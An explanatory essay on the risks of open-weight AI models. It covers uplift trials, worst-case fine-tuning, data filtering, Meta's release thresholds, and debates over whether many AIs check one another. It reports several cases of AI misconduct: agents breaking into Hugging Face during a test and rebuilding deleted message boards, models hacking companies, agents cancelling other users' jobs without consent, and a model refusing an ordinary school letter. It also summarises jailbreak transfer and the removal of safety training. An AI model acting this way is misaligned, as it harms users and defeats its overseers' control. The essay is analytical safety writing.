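OpenAI tested Zuckerberg's baseline in January 2024 by asking 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students about the steps involved in creating a biological threat. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, the biologists with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher than those without it, and the students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the experiment gave Zuckerberg's claim some support for the models of that time.

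A year later Anthropic got a different result in a small trial that asked people to write plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 per cent on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63 per cent. Anthropic released the model in May 2025 under stricter safeguards than it had used before, because it could no longer rule out that such a model would give serious help.

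Someone with a good written plan still has much to do before they have a weapon. In a larger trial in the summer of 2025, 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks related to producing a virus. Of those with AI models, 5.2 per cent completed the core series, compared with 6.6 per cent of those with only the internet. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks, but the difference could have been due to chance. Because so few people in either group finished, the trial could not rule out a moderate benefit from AI, and models have improved considerably since then.

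These experiments suggest that a search engine is no longer an adequate baseline for judging how much a model helps with planning and advice, but that practical skill remains a serious obstacle. The models in the first two experiments were closed. But open models trail the best closed ones by some months, so if a closed model gives some kind of help one year, a model that anyone can download is likely to give it the next.

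### OpenAI's worst-case test

A downloaded model comes without its developer's filters and monitoring, and a skilled person can remove the refusals the developer trained into it. A realistic safety test for open weights therefore has to cover both the model as released and the versions an attacker could make from it.

Before OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, it tested what a capable attacker with plenty of computing power could do with it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), by Eric Wallace and colleagues, describes how the company trained versions of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and in breaking into computers. It then compared these versions with its closed model o3 and with leading open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

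Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, which OpenAI had rated below its threshold for high risk in both fields. It might add slightly, but not substantially, to the biological abilities already available from other open models. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

This was a much harder test than checking whether a model refuses bad requests. It still depended on OpenAI being at least as good at bringing out dangerous abilities as a future attacker, who would have better tools and years to try. The comparison with other open models also used the moving baseline, so it showed that one more release would change little in August 2025, but not that open models as a whole were harmless.

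The comparison with o3 has also quickly become dated. From July 2025, OpenAI applied its high-risk biological safeguards to its leading models, including GPT-5.2 that December. Six months later, the open-weight GLM-5.2 roughly matched GPT-5.2 overall. General ability is only a rough guide to biological ability, but anyone can now download a model about as capable overall as one that OpenAI considered risky enough to need special protection.

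### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If people can remove safeguards after release, a developer could instead try to keep the model from ever learning the dangerous material. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a collaboration that included EleutherAI and Britain's AISI. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens of text. For some models, they first used automatic filters to remove documents that could help someone make biological weapons. The filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computation needed for training.

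The filtered models did much worse than the others on questions about dangerous biology and about as well on unrelated subjects. When the researchers tried to restore the missing knowledge with further training, the filtered models resisted up to 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models with earlier kinds of safeguard could withstand. That is a useful barrier, though 300 million tokens is only about 0.05 per cent of the text the models originally learned from. A well-equipped group could train on more, but it would need to find or write suitable material, and people with the expertise to do that need the model's help less.

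A more basic limit of filtering is that a filtered model could still use the missing information when the researchers gave it to the model, for instance as a search result. Filtering therefore brings a model closer to Zuckerberg's description, in which the dangerous facts come from the internet and not from the weights. But the model can still explain and combine those facts, which a search engine cannot do.

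The experiment also used small models and measured dangerous knowledge mainly with multiple-choice questions. A much larger model might use the ordinary biology that remained to work out some of what the filters removed. Filtering also makes models less useful to legitimate scientists, because vaccine research draws on some of the same knowledge. It is still the most promising safeguard for open weights, because it doesn't rely on a separate mechanism that an attacker could remove.

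### What official tests add

In September 2025 government testers at CAISI reported that DeepSeek's most secure model at the time complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when they used a common method of getting round safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for the American models they tested. Developers can therefore make refusals much more reliable than DeepSeek had. This matters for the many people who use a model unmodified, but much less against someone prepared to alter the weights.

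Capability test results became more worrying in 2026. In AISI's computer-security tests, GLM-5.2 was only months behind closed models. GLM-5.3 then came close to Claude Mythos Preview, which only selected defenders could use.

When Zuckerberg wrote his letter, anyone could pay to use the best closed models, so an open model of similar strength gave most attackers little new apart from privacy and freedom from bans. Ordinary attackers could not buy access to Mythos Preview, so an open model with comparable abilities adds far more marginal risk than it would have if Mythos Preview had been on general sale. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues found little evidence that open models helped attackers discover software flaws, but that finding no longer holds for the models people can download now.

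### Attacks that used open models

Investigators have identified the open-weight model used in a few cases. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team described LAMEHUG, malicious software that attackers had emailed to government officials. Once on a victim's computer, it used Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen2.5-Coder to write commands for gathering documents and information about the machine. The team linked the attack, with moderate confidence, to a hacking group that Western governments connect to Russian military intelligence.

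The model did fairly simple work in this attack, and a competent programmer could have written the commands in advance. The attackers ran it through an online service at Hugging Face rather than on their own hardware, so the host could in principle have noticed and blocked them. The case shows that serious attackers are willing to use open models, but it is weak evidence that the model let them do anything new.

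A month later the security company ESET announced that it had found the first ransomware (software that locks a victim's files and demands payment) to use an AI model, gpt-oss. The program turned out to be an experiment by researchers at New York University that worked, at least as a demonstration, but had no known victims.

The public record probably understates how often people misuse open models compared with closed ones. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic could see the activity on its own systems, ban the accounts and warn the targets. If the group had run an open model on its own computers, no company would have had those records, and investigators might have found only the stolen data and some traces of the break-in. A count of known cases therefore cannot show which kind of model criminals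 use more. It also cannot measure marginal risk, because that depends on what the attackers could have done without the model.

### Biology and the cost of waiting

Zuckerberg accepts that biological and chemical misuse calls for "additional humility", because there are few precedents to show how likely it is. In Meta's 2026 essay, he points out that people have been able to synthesise harmful compounds for decades but have rarely done so on a significant scale. He suggests that such attacks may be rare because they offer less money than cyberattacks. He says that if harmful examples begin to emerge, "we should adjust our strategy".

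In the meantime, he wants laboratories to keep reducing these risks in their models, but he thinks two other measures matter more. He wants governments to control the production and distribution of dangerous materials, which he expects to be easier than controlling knowledge, and to approve treatments faster so that society can respond quickly to a new disease.

The argument depends heavily on why attacks have been rare. If few people want to carry them out, better advice from AI will change little, but if the few who do have mostly lacked the skill, AI could remove the obstacle that has stopped them. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, also tried to make biological weapons and failed, despite having money, laboratories and trained scientists. Its history suggests that lack of skill was an obstacle for at least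 one group with a strong motive, and that the motive does not have to be financial.

Unlike safeguards in models, controls on materials work whichever model an attacker uses, but they have gaps. Many laboratories order custom DNA from commercial suppliers, who are supposed to check for dangerous sequences. In a test that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported in 2024, 36 of 38 suppliers filled orders that should have raised questions, for pieces of a dangerous virus's DNA. The following year, a team led by Microsoft found that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software often missed them. The team worked with suppliers to improve the software, which then caught about 97 per cent of the redesigned toxins most likely to work. Society can therefore strengthen these controls after a weakness comes to light, as Zuckerberg hopes, but in 2024 they were too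 weak to rely on.

Once harm appears, a developer can change only what it releases next, because nobody can recall published weights. Existing copies may become more dangerous as people connect them to better tools and train them further. Waiting for examples works reasonably well for fraud, where many small cases give warning before the total damage becomes very large, but with an infectious disease the first clear example might be the catastrophe.

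Defenders of release can answer that withholding one model would achieve little if another company soon publishes an equally capable one. That is often true of a single decision, because several Chinese companies are close behind the frontier. But every developer can make the same argument, and if they all do, nobody considers whether they should all stop releasing weights.

### Meta's thresholds and its October release

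Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, now in its second version, sets out when the company considers a model too dangerous to publish. It covers chemical and biological attacks, cyberattacks, and loss of control over AI, but only outcomes that are plausible, catastrophic, "net new", and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Meta calls an outcome "net new" if nobody could currently bring it about using existing tools and resources but no general-purpose AI.

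Under that last condition, Meta measures marginal risk against a fixed baseline, a world without general-purpose AI, so earlier releases do not make the next one look safer. The other conditions exclude a lot. Fake sexual images are among the clearest harms from open weights, but the framework doesn't cover them because their harm builds up gradually. Meta says it handles such harms through other processes.

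Two senior Meta employees, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, rate each model before it has any safeguards.

| Rating | When it applies | What Meta may do |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate or lower | The model could not contribute substantially to any of the catastrophes Meta has identified | Release it |
| High | Releasing the model could contribute substantially to one of them | Release it only if safeguards bring the risk down to moderate |
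| Critical | Developing the model further could contribute substantially, or releasing it would uniquely enable an attack and Meta cannot reduce the risk in the planned form of release | Restrict access to the weights, and continue only if the risk is within acceptable levels |

For computer security, Meta begins with simple hacking exercises and gives the model ten attempts at each. If the model solves fewer than 75 per cent in every category, its rating is moderate or lower. Allowing ten attempts makes the test sensitive. A model with probability *p* of solving an exercise in one attempt has a probability of 1 − (1 − *p*)^10 of solving it at least once in ten, so if all the exercises were equally hard, a *p* of about 13 per cent would be enough to reach 75 per cent.

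A model that reaches the mark is provisionally rated high until it has faced more realistic tests. Meta says the rating would be confirmed if, for example, the model broke into a simulated company network from start to finish without setting off standard alarms, or produced a working attack on a critical flaw in popular software. By that standard, a model as good at finding and exploiting flaws as Mythos Preview would probably be rated high.

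For biology, Meta gives an example of the safeguards it would accept for a model above the moderate level. The model must refuse or answer safely at least 80 per cent of the time on one test of dangerous requests, and at least 40 per cent of the time when testers use typical methods of getting round its safeguards. These rates may be tolerable for a closed model, which Meta can also monitor, but they offer little protection with open weights, because an attacker can remove the refusals altogether.

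The framework partly accounts for this. When Meta considers an open release, it must assume that attackers can train the model further, and it must try such training itself to estimate the model's greatest possible abilities, much as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Under a strict reading, Meta could hardly ever publish the weights of a model with a high biological rating, since no refusal training would reliably lower the risk. But Meta can also consider practical barriers, such as the cost of an attack or the need for a laboratory, so the ratings depend heavily on the judgement of the people who assign them.

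Meta's recent open models are Muse Glimmer, from August 2026, and Muse Spark Open, from 15 October. The model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B*, rates the smaller model's chemical and biological risk as moderate or lower. Muse Spark Open is a harder case because it is much more capable and began as a closed model. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies it as version 1.2 of Muse Spark.

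When Meta launched the original Muse Spark in April, it tested the model before and after adding protections. It credited the model's refusals on biological and chemical weapons to filtered training data, safety training and guardrails in the surrounding system. Someone who downloads the weights gets a model trained on the filtered data, but can undo the safety training and never receives the guardrails. The favourable results for the closed versions in Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* and *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* therefore cannot establish whether the open version is safe.

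Meta gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training for this reason. In its announcement, Meta reports "strong safeguards across risk categories measured" and says the model met the company's thresholds for release. The announcement contains no safety figures. Meta refers readers to the model card for detailed results and promises a full evaluation report "soon". The announcement also mentions a Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, so the thresholds may differ from those in the second version of the older framework.

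The full report on an open model should come out before the weights. An outsider who finds a mistake in the safety tests after release can still persuade a company to withdraw a closed model, but the company can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. In the second version of its framework, Meta promises a report "in a timely manner" around each release, and a prompt update when a closed model becomes open, but it does not commit to giving outsiders time to read either one before it releases the weights.

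Meta has kept a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, closed. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, gave security and performance as the reasons (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). The thresholds may have affected that decision, though a company also has commercial reasons to keep its best model closed.

Muse Spark Open probably added little to what attackers could already download, since Chinese open models were at least as capable. That is reassuring about this release, but it depends on comparing the model with whatever is already available, a moving baseline that Meta's own framework avoids.

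## Whether many holders of strong AI keep one another in check

If someone downloads an open model to attack other people, defenders can download it too. Supporters of openness have argued since 2015 that this makes it safe to spread strong AI widely, because the many people with good intentions would contain the few without them. They have since changed their minds about who would restrain whom.

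### Three versions of the argument

The journalist Steven Levy interviewed Elon Musk and Sam Altman when they announced OpenAI in December 2015. In the extracts quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), Musk said that having many AIs was probably better than having a few, and that it would be good to tie AI to individual people's will. Levy asked whether OpenAI would be helping a "Dr. Evil" who used its work. Altman replied that most humans are good and can collectively contain the rest, and he expected "many, many AIs" to stop the occasional bad actor in the same way. He feared a single AI a billion times more powerful than anything else, because nobody could counteract it if it went wrong or Dr. Evil got hold of it.

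Altman argued that the many holders of strong AI would keep a bad one in check, but he also said that people who adapted OpenAI's work would not have to share the result. A Dr. Evil could therefore start with the same system as everyone else and improve it in secret. The argument works only if such improvements stay small, or if others soon make similar ones.

In a passage of his 2024 letter that Time quotes, Zuckerberg argued instead that as long as everyone has models of a similar generation, "governments and institutions with more compute resources" will be able to check bad actors who have less compute.

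Meta's 2026 essay combines the two ideas. Besides the superintelligent lawyer, Zuckerberg imagines a single person with a superintelligence for computer security, who could break into almost any system. He argues that if everyone had one, people would use them to find and repair weaknesses, and every system would be safer than it is today. People don't have to be good for this to work, as long as they have competing interests and comparable tools.

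| Statement | Who restrains whom | Assumption about compute | Assumption about speed | Assumption about motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk and Altman, 2015 | The well-meaning majority restrains a few bad actors | No bad actor has more than the majority combined | Nobody pulls far ahead before others can respond | Most people are good, and their AIs do what they want |
| Zuckerberg, 2024 | Governments and large institutions restrain small groups | The defenders have more | Everyone has models of a similar generation | Large institutions want to stop harm |
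| Zuckerberg, 2026 | Everyone restrains everyone else, and the police and armed forces restrain criminals | People direct most of it, though the authorities have more than any criminal | No self-improving system escapes the others' reach | Competing interests are enough, if each agent is loyal to its user |

The lawyer example depends on a judge, a body of law and officials who enforce the ruling. Without a court, two people with equally brilliant lawyers would argue better but have no one to settle their dispute. The example also assumes that the lawyers are equally good. Meta plans to give everyone a free version and sell extra compute by auction, so a rich litigant could still pay for an AI lawyer to spend longer on the case.

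Spreading power is also in tension with relying on larger actors to police smaller ones. Zuckerberg wants a balance that favours individuals, yet he wants the authorities to have more compute than the people they restrain, and sometimes better models. These aims could be compatible. Suppose a government controls 20 per cent of a country's compute, the largest criminal group has 0.1 per cent and other people have the rest. The government can overpower the criminals, and citizens could still resist the government if they acted together. But they would need to keep access to their share during the conflict, and most AI compute is in data centres that a few companies own. A government that controlled those companies could cut its opponents off, leaving them with only what they could run on their own machines.

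Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, told Time that "not all 'large actors' are benevolent". In 2026 Zuckerberg acknowledged the danger of government tyranny and promised agents with a private mode, in which even Meta could not see a user's information. That would make surveillance harder, but restraining the government would still depend mostly on courts and elections. In countries where courts and elections are weak, relying on larger actors to check smaller ones mainly helps whoever is already in power.

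### Alexander's reply to OpenAI

Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, published his essay within days of OpenAI's launch. He compares the company's plan to an imaginary project of the 1920s whose backers worry that the first country with an atomic bomb will rule the world. To prevent this, they invent a bomb that anyone can build from the parts of a Model T car and send the instructions to every household. The plan prevents a monopoly, but hardly anyone can build the bomb safely, because any mistake sets it off and destroys half the planet.

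Alexander expected the first superintelligence to escape human control altogether, so he thought Musk and Altman were wrong to worry about who would *use* it. He would regard it as a victory if anyone, even Dr. Evil, could make it do what they wanted. He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests a system until confident in it, and Dr. Amoral, who doesn't bother. Once Dr. Good publishes unfinished work, Dr. Amoral can switch it on. Altman's good majority would not help, because the outcome depends on the least careful person with enough computers.

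Alexander accepted that OpenAI's approach made most sense if AI improved slowly, because there would then be many roughly equal systems, which people could adjust until they cooperated well. He was more worried about a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from far below human ability to far above it in a very short time. He imagined a scale of how much evolution each animal's intelligence required, with cows at 90, chimpanzees at 99 and humans at 100. The step from chimpanzees to humans is tiny on this scale but makes an enormous practical difference, and an AI might take the next step just as easily. In his example, an AI is as smart as a cow on 1 January, and by 1 February it has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and started building a ring around the sun.

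Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, answered the point about speed by considering how much computing power the first human-level AI would require. If it requires a lot, Dr. Amoral needs much more than a copy of the design. Hibbard also wanted to turn public opinion against secret, large-scale AI projects. Alexander's caution would do little to prevent such projects.

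Progress so far looks more like Alexander's slow case. Several companies have improved their models step by step over years, and open models have followed some months behind. The rough equality that the 2015 argument depends on therefore exists, at least for now, but it doesn't address Alexander's worry about control.

Alexander also doubted that monopoly was a serious enough danger to justify the risk. People had once feared that Microsoft would take over the internet, he wrote, but Apple and Google outcompeted it. Governments can break up companies that grow too strong, so an AI company could overpower a government only if its system improved too fast for officials to react. Anyone else's AI would then have little time to help. This argument answers the fear of an ordinary monopoly well, but it is weaker against the fear that a government would use AI against its own citizens.

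### Bostrom's doubts about a world with many AIs

Alexander's argument is mostly about how the first superintelligence arrives. Bostrom also considers what would happen afterwards if many people or organisations had one.

Bostrom distinguishes a singleton from capture by a small group. A singleton has one decision-making agency at the top, and could be a democratic world federation or a global dictatorship. Capture concerns whose wishes shape the future. If two dictators divided the planet and kept arming against each other, a very small group would have captured the future without forming a singleton. Someone can therefore oppose capture and still want a singleton. Bostrom expects openness to make both less likely. Zuckerberg treats centralisation as a single danger, and told Axios that he worried about it more than about any of the specific risks others discuss (Axios, *Zuckerberg*, 2026).

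Bostrom sees a use for a singleton because attack may take far fewer resources than defence. He imagines a microorganism that is cheap to design but prohibitively expensive to guard against. Sooner or later someone would release it, perhaps by accident, in a war, for blackmail or to end the world. If each of *N* independent holders has a probability *p* of releasing it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With *p* at one in a thousand, the chance is about 0.5 per cent for five holders and 63 per cent for a thousand. Fear of retaliation may lower *p* for some holders, but it cannot prevent an accident or deter someone who wants to die. A small number of holders could also agree on joint controls more easily than a large number.

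The calculation counts against openness only if attack has such an advantage. Where defence is easy, additional holders may make everyone safer, as Zuckerberg expects for computer security. Bostrom argues that a world with many independent powers has no way to escape the danger if even one important technology favours attack, though he doesn't claim to know which technologies will.

He also considers the hope that rival AIs would restrain any system that escaped control, and finds it "quite problematic as an argument for openness". The existence of many AIs does not guarantee that any of them will serve humans. He points out that many modern humans once competed with one another, and that this did little to help the other human species that shared the planet with them.

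Bostrom sketches a more hopeful version in which developers give their AIs different goals, no AI is strong enough to seize control, and the AIs compete for human customers as companies do. But companies compete peacefully because a state enforces the law. If no state can regulate the AIs, he suggests, 17th-century Europe may be a better comparison. The AIs would resemble the strong states of the time, and human populations would resemble the small principalities that had to side with one of those states and hope it won.

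Even AIs that obey their owners could cause harm when they interact. In the Flash Crash of 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes as automatic trading programs reacted to one another. Those programs were very simple, and Bostrom expects that systems able to plan will fail in new ways.

### Does distributing power solve the control problem?

Zuckerberg's 2026 essay revived this dispute. Platformer's column *Superintelligence is a dragon* objects that Zuckerberg redefines safety as a question of who has power, when the more urgent question is whether people can control the systems at all. OpenAI's agents had just broken into Hugging Face during a test. The column also says Zuckerberg's essay doesn't address harms that leave no chance to learn from mistakes, such as an engineered pandemic. Its writer discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

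Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, made a similar objection in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026). He noted that AI models, including one of Meta's, had recently hacked other companies on at least three occasions, and asked why Meta thought anyone could control something far more capable.

Meta answers that people's values conflict too much for any single superintelligence to be benevolent to everyone. Zuckerberg cites a leading model that refused to help draft a letter to a school's prospective parents on the grounds that standardised testing was unethical. He would give each person an agent that shares their goals, within legal and safety limits, and let the agents compete.

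This is a reasonable answer to whose values an AI should follow, but it leaves open how to build an AI that reliably follows them. If a company cannot make one agent do what its user wants, giving the same agent to a billion people spreads the failure. Zuckerberg's claim that mass adoption would prove alignment is also too strong. Users see how an agent handles their email and shopping, but they may learn very little from this about how it would behave in a rare situation where it could gain a great deal by disobeying.

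Zuckerberg's own worry about self-improvement shows how much the balance depends on speed. He supposes that an AI might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence out of each gigawatt of electricity. If it ran on 2 per cent of the world's compute, it would have the equivalent of 200 units against 98 for everyone else, and slightly less than 1 per cent would be enough to match the rest. He thinks a balance could survive if several laboratories reached this stage at about the same time, though he is not sure anyone could rely on their systems to be benevolent. His plan to keep up by building more compute works only if other laboratories achieve similar gains before the leader can use its advantage.

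Musk now also favours a more formal check. Fortune reported that in the summer of 2026 he wanted rival laboratories to review one another's leading models before release, with the government as a last resort. Competitors have both the expertise and a motive to find faults, but the existence of many AIs would not be enough, because the reviews would also need rules about access and about what happens when a reviewer finds a fault.

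### Attack and repair in 2026

Computer security offers the best evidence so far, because attackers and defenders already use similar models. An attacker may need only one weakness, while a defender has to deal with all of them. Suppose a network has *n* flaws, defenders repair each in time with probability *p*, and attackers find each with probability *q*. If these events are independent, the chance of a break-in is:

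1 − (1 − (1 − *p*)*q*)^*n*

With 50 flaws, a 95 per cent chance that each is repaired in time and a 50 per cent chance that attackers find it, the chance of a break-in is about 72 per cent. If better AI raises the chance of timely repair to 99 per cent and the chance of discovery to 90 per cent, the chance of a break-in falls to 36 per cent. If attackers improve by the same amount but repairs take as long as before, it rises to 90 per cent. Zuckerberg could therefore be right that security improves when everyone has the same AI, but only if defenders can use it to produce repairs that people install.

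On 3 November 2026 Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned of an unprecedented rise in cyber incidents in the coming months, but also said AI was helping people to find and fix flaws faster than ever (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploit such flaws.

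These figures count repairs by the software's makers. They support Zuckerberg's view, but they leave out how many known flaws remain unrepaired and how many users have installed the repairs. If people find 1,500 flaws a month and the makers repair 1,000, the backlog grows by 500 a month, even if 1,000 repairs is a record. An update also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what was wrong.

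Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI. Its warning, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, concerned software that lets AI agents carry out much of an attack. Security testers developed such programs to probe clients' defences, and criminals have since adopted them. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency's view that attacks became cheaper and faster largely because these programs were widely available and worked with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers provide unauthorised access to closed models. One program, Artex, was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission.

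According to the NCSC, the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, and their tools gave the typical attacker no new capability. The AI mostly let them do familiar things faster, more cheaply and more persistently. These findings are compatible with Horne's speech, since attackers can do more damage through old weaknesses before they exploit many newly discovered ones.

The rise is evidence against the idea that access to similar models automatically protects everyone. Large institutions have far more compute than these attackers, who still attacked organisations in several sectors. But the NCSC did not separate attacks using open models from those using resold access to closed ones. It also could not count the attacks that better defences prevented, or know how many criminals would have managed to carry out their attacks without open models. The report therefore shows that open models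 help attackers, but not that openness has made computer systems less secure overall.

Defenders also face limits that more compute does not remove. NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* warns that they cannot use AI the way attackers do, though it says there is much they can do. One likely reason is that an attacker can let an agent try a thousand things without caring what breaks, while a hospital cannot let an agent experiment on the computers that run its wards. Someone has to test each change, and small organisations may have nobody to do it.

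Defenders also have less time to respond. On 1 December NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* told all organisations that progress in frontier models had changed the risks they face. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that two models had solved AISI's hardest hacking test, which contained no deliberately planted flaw. NCSC advised organisations to connect fewer systems to the internet and to install security fixes within hours. A large bank may manage that, but few village schools or family businesses could, whatever model they download.

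Zuckerberg, however, writes in his essay that companies handling security incidents, such as Hugging Face, had recently relied on widely available open models to repair weaknesses. OpenAI's agents had just broken into Hugging Face, so a smaller company was using open models to recover from an attack by a much larger company's closed ones. That is close to what supporters of openness hope for. A defender with a downloaded model doesn't need the owner's permission to examine dangerous code, and no company can switch the model off halfway through.

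But Zuckerberg mentions the example in only one sentence and doesn't say which models Hugging Face used or how much they contributed. The repairs also came after the break-in, so the case supports the claim that open models help victims recover, but it is little evidence that they would have prevented the attack.

### When many systems share a flaw

The same break-in illustrates Bostrom's warning about copies. Most of the agents in OpenAI's test ran on one model, and hundreds of them joined the attack, so the large number of agents did not provide many independent checks. According to Platformer, the agents rebuilt their message boards after OpenAI found and deleted them. The agents had similar tasks as well as similar training, so the case is extreme. Personal agents with different users would probably be more varied.

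How much the systems differ depends on the models they are built on. If ten independent systems each miss a particular danger 10 per cent of the time, all ten miss it only once in ten billion cases. But if there is a 1 per cent chance that the danger falls into a blind spot they share, all ten miss it at least once in a hundred cases, and adding more systems with the same blind spot does not lower that minimum.

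Elliot Kim and colleagues measured shared mistakes across more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Two models that picked at random among three wrong answers would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Shashwat Goel and colleagues likewise found that models' mistakes become more similar as their abilities improve.

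Both studies relied mainly on ordinary test questions. A shared mistake about chemistry does not prove that two models would both ignore a dangerous instruction or help each other deceive their users. Some questions may also be so misleading that any competent reader would tend to make the same error. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that rival companies' models will fail independently.

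Attacks on safeguards provide more direct evidence. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used open models to find strings of characters that made a model comply with harmful requests. Many of the strings also worked on closed models that the researchers could not inspect. They often worked on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, but only about 2 per cent of the time on Anthropic's Claude 2. Models from different companies therefore share some weaknesses, though differences in how companies build and train them can still provide protection.

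Openness can both increase and reduce diversity among AIs, as Bostrom expected. It allows more developers to build AI, but it also lets them start from the same code. He notes that a single developer could deliberately create a varied and balanced set of AIs, though its systems would probably resemble each other more than those of several developers would. He therefore considers the net effect of openness on diversity uncertain. Open weights make copying even easier than open code does, so thousands of fine-tuned models can inherit the faults of one original.

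Meta's plan has the same weakness. If billions of people use agents that run on Meta's models, a fault in the underlying model could affect all the agents at once, even though their goals may differ. Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future told Chan and Ortutay that he agrees with Zuckerberg that open-source AI is important for protection against AI hacking. But he says only Meta would benefit if everyone used systems that Meta designed, even fully open ones. Zuckerberg does say the balance would be stronger if there were several frontier laboratories whose models had different values. Having that variety of models matters more for safety than the number of people with an agent.

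### One agent each, or one for everyone

Even agents without a common flaw may serve their users badly when they have to share something. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested this with five leading models in 77 scenarios. In some runs, one agent acted for all the users. In others, each user had a separate agent, and the agents could usually message one another.

The users wanted different things from a limited resource, and no agent had instructions to harm anyone. In one setting, for example, four to sixteen researchers had to share a budget for overnight computing jobs, and the budget was too small for all of them. In another, urgent patients needed appointments at a fully booked clinic, so an agent had to move a routine patient to a new time. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5 first, then Claude Sonnet 5.

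| What the users shared | Measure of success | One agent for everyone | One agent each, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | Value of finished jobs, compared with the best possible | 64%, 32% | 30%, 12% |
| A queue for adding code to a program | Value of the code added, compared with the best possible | 92%, 93% | 81%, 78% |
| A clinic's calendar | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84%, 74% | 71%, 65% |
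| A group order or booking | One user's special request respected | About twice as often as with separate agents | About half as often as with one agent |

Separate agents failed in several ways. In the computing task, many never acted, especially in larger groups. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that did something fell from 66 per cent in groups of four to 10 per cent in groups of sixteen. Agents from OpenAI and Alibaba cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without their consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run on average, while Opus 5 agents never did. In group bookings, agents often completed the order before reading a message about someone's request.

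More communication did not always improve results. At the clinic, Opus 5 agents succeeded in 81 per cent of cases when they could not message each other directly and in about 70 per cent when they could. Without direct messaging, they still had the calendar and shared patient notes, which contained much of the information they needed.

The experiment shows that a group can be harmed without a Dr. Evil, or even an agent that disobeys its user. It also supports Bostrom's point about the value of coordination. But the single agent had every user's request and no interest of its own, so Paliskara and colleagues in effect compared many agents with a benevolent central authority. Zuckerberg objects that nobody can count on such an authority existing. The experiment cannot test that objection, and it did not test whether separate agents would stop a malicious one. The researchers also judged success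 mainly by the result for the group, while some users might prefer an agent that acts only for them.

Shen, Zhu and colleagues studied teams of AI agents working towards a common goal in simulated companies. The teams were more effective than single agents but behaved less ethically, even though each agent was trained to behave well. Companies and markets have rules that restrain groups of people, but Anthropic warns that existing institutions assume oversight at human speed is enough. That assumption may fail if agents come to deal mostly with one another.

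Paliskara and colleagues found that fairly simple rules could remove much of the disadvantage. At the clinic, they told every agent to insist on a same-day visit for urgent patients, to act on information from relatives, and to make the booking before ending the call. Success with separate Opus 5 agents rose from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, above the single agent's original 84.3. In the computing task, a lead agent told to put the most valuable jobs first helped groups of four and eight beat the single agent. For the code queue, Opus 5 agents did about as well without a leader once they all knew the order of priority.

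Separate agents can therefore do very well under common rules, but someone has to write the rules and get everyone to accept them. The researchers could put the rules into every agent's instructions, whereas nobody has that power over people who run open models on their own computers.

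## Openness, the race and the option of pausing

The companies that build the leading models have no common rules. Each might like more time for safety work, but a company that takes it alone may fall behind those that don't. Bostrom thought openness would make this problem worse, and he considered this its most serious drawback.

### Why a leader needs time to spare

Bostrom starts from the possibility that some safety work has to wait until the AI exists, because the solution to the control problem may depend on the details of one particular system. Even a developer that rushed to win the race could install a general solution worked out in advance. If the solution is specific to the system, the developer must build most of the system, stop making it smarter and then finish the controls, which takes six months in his example.

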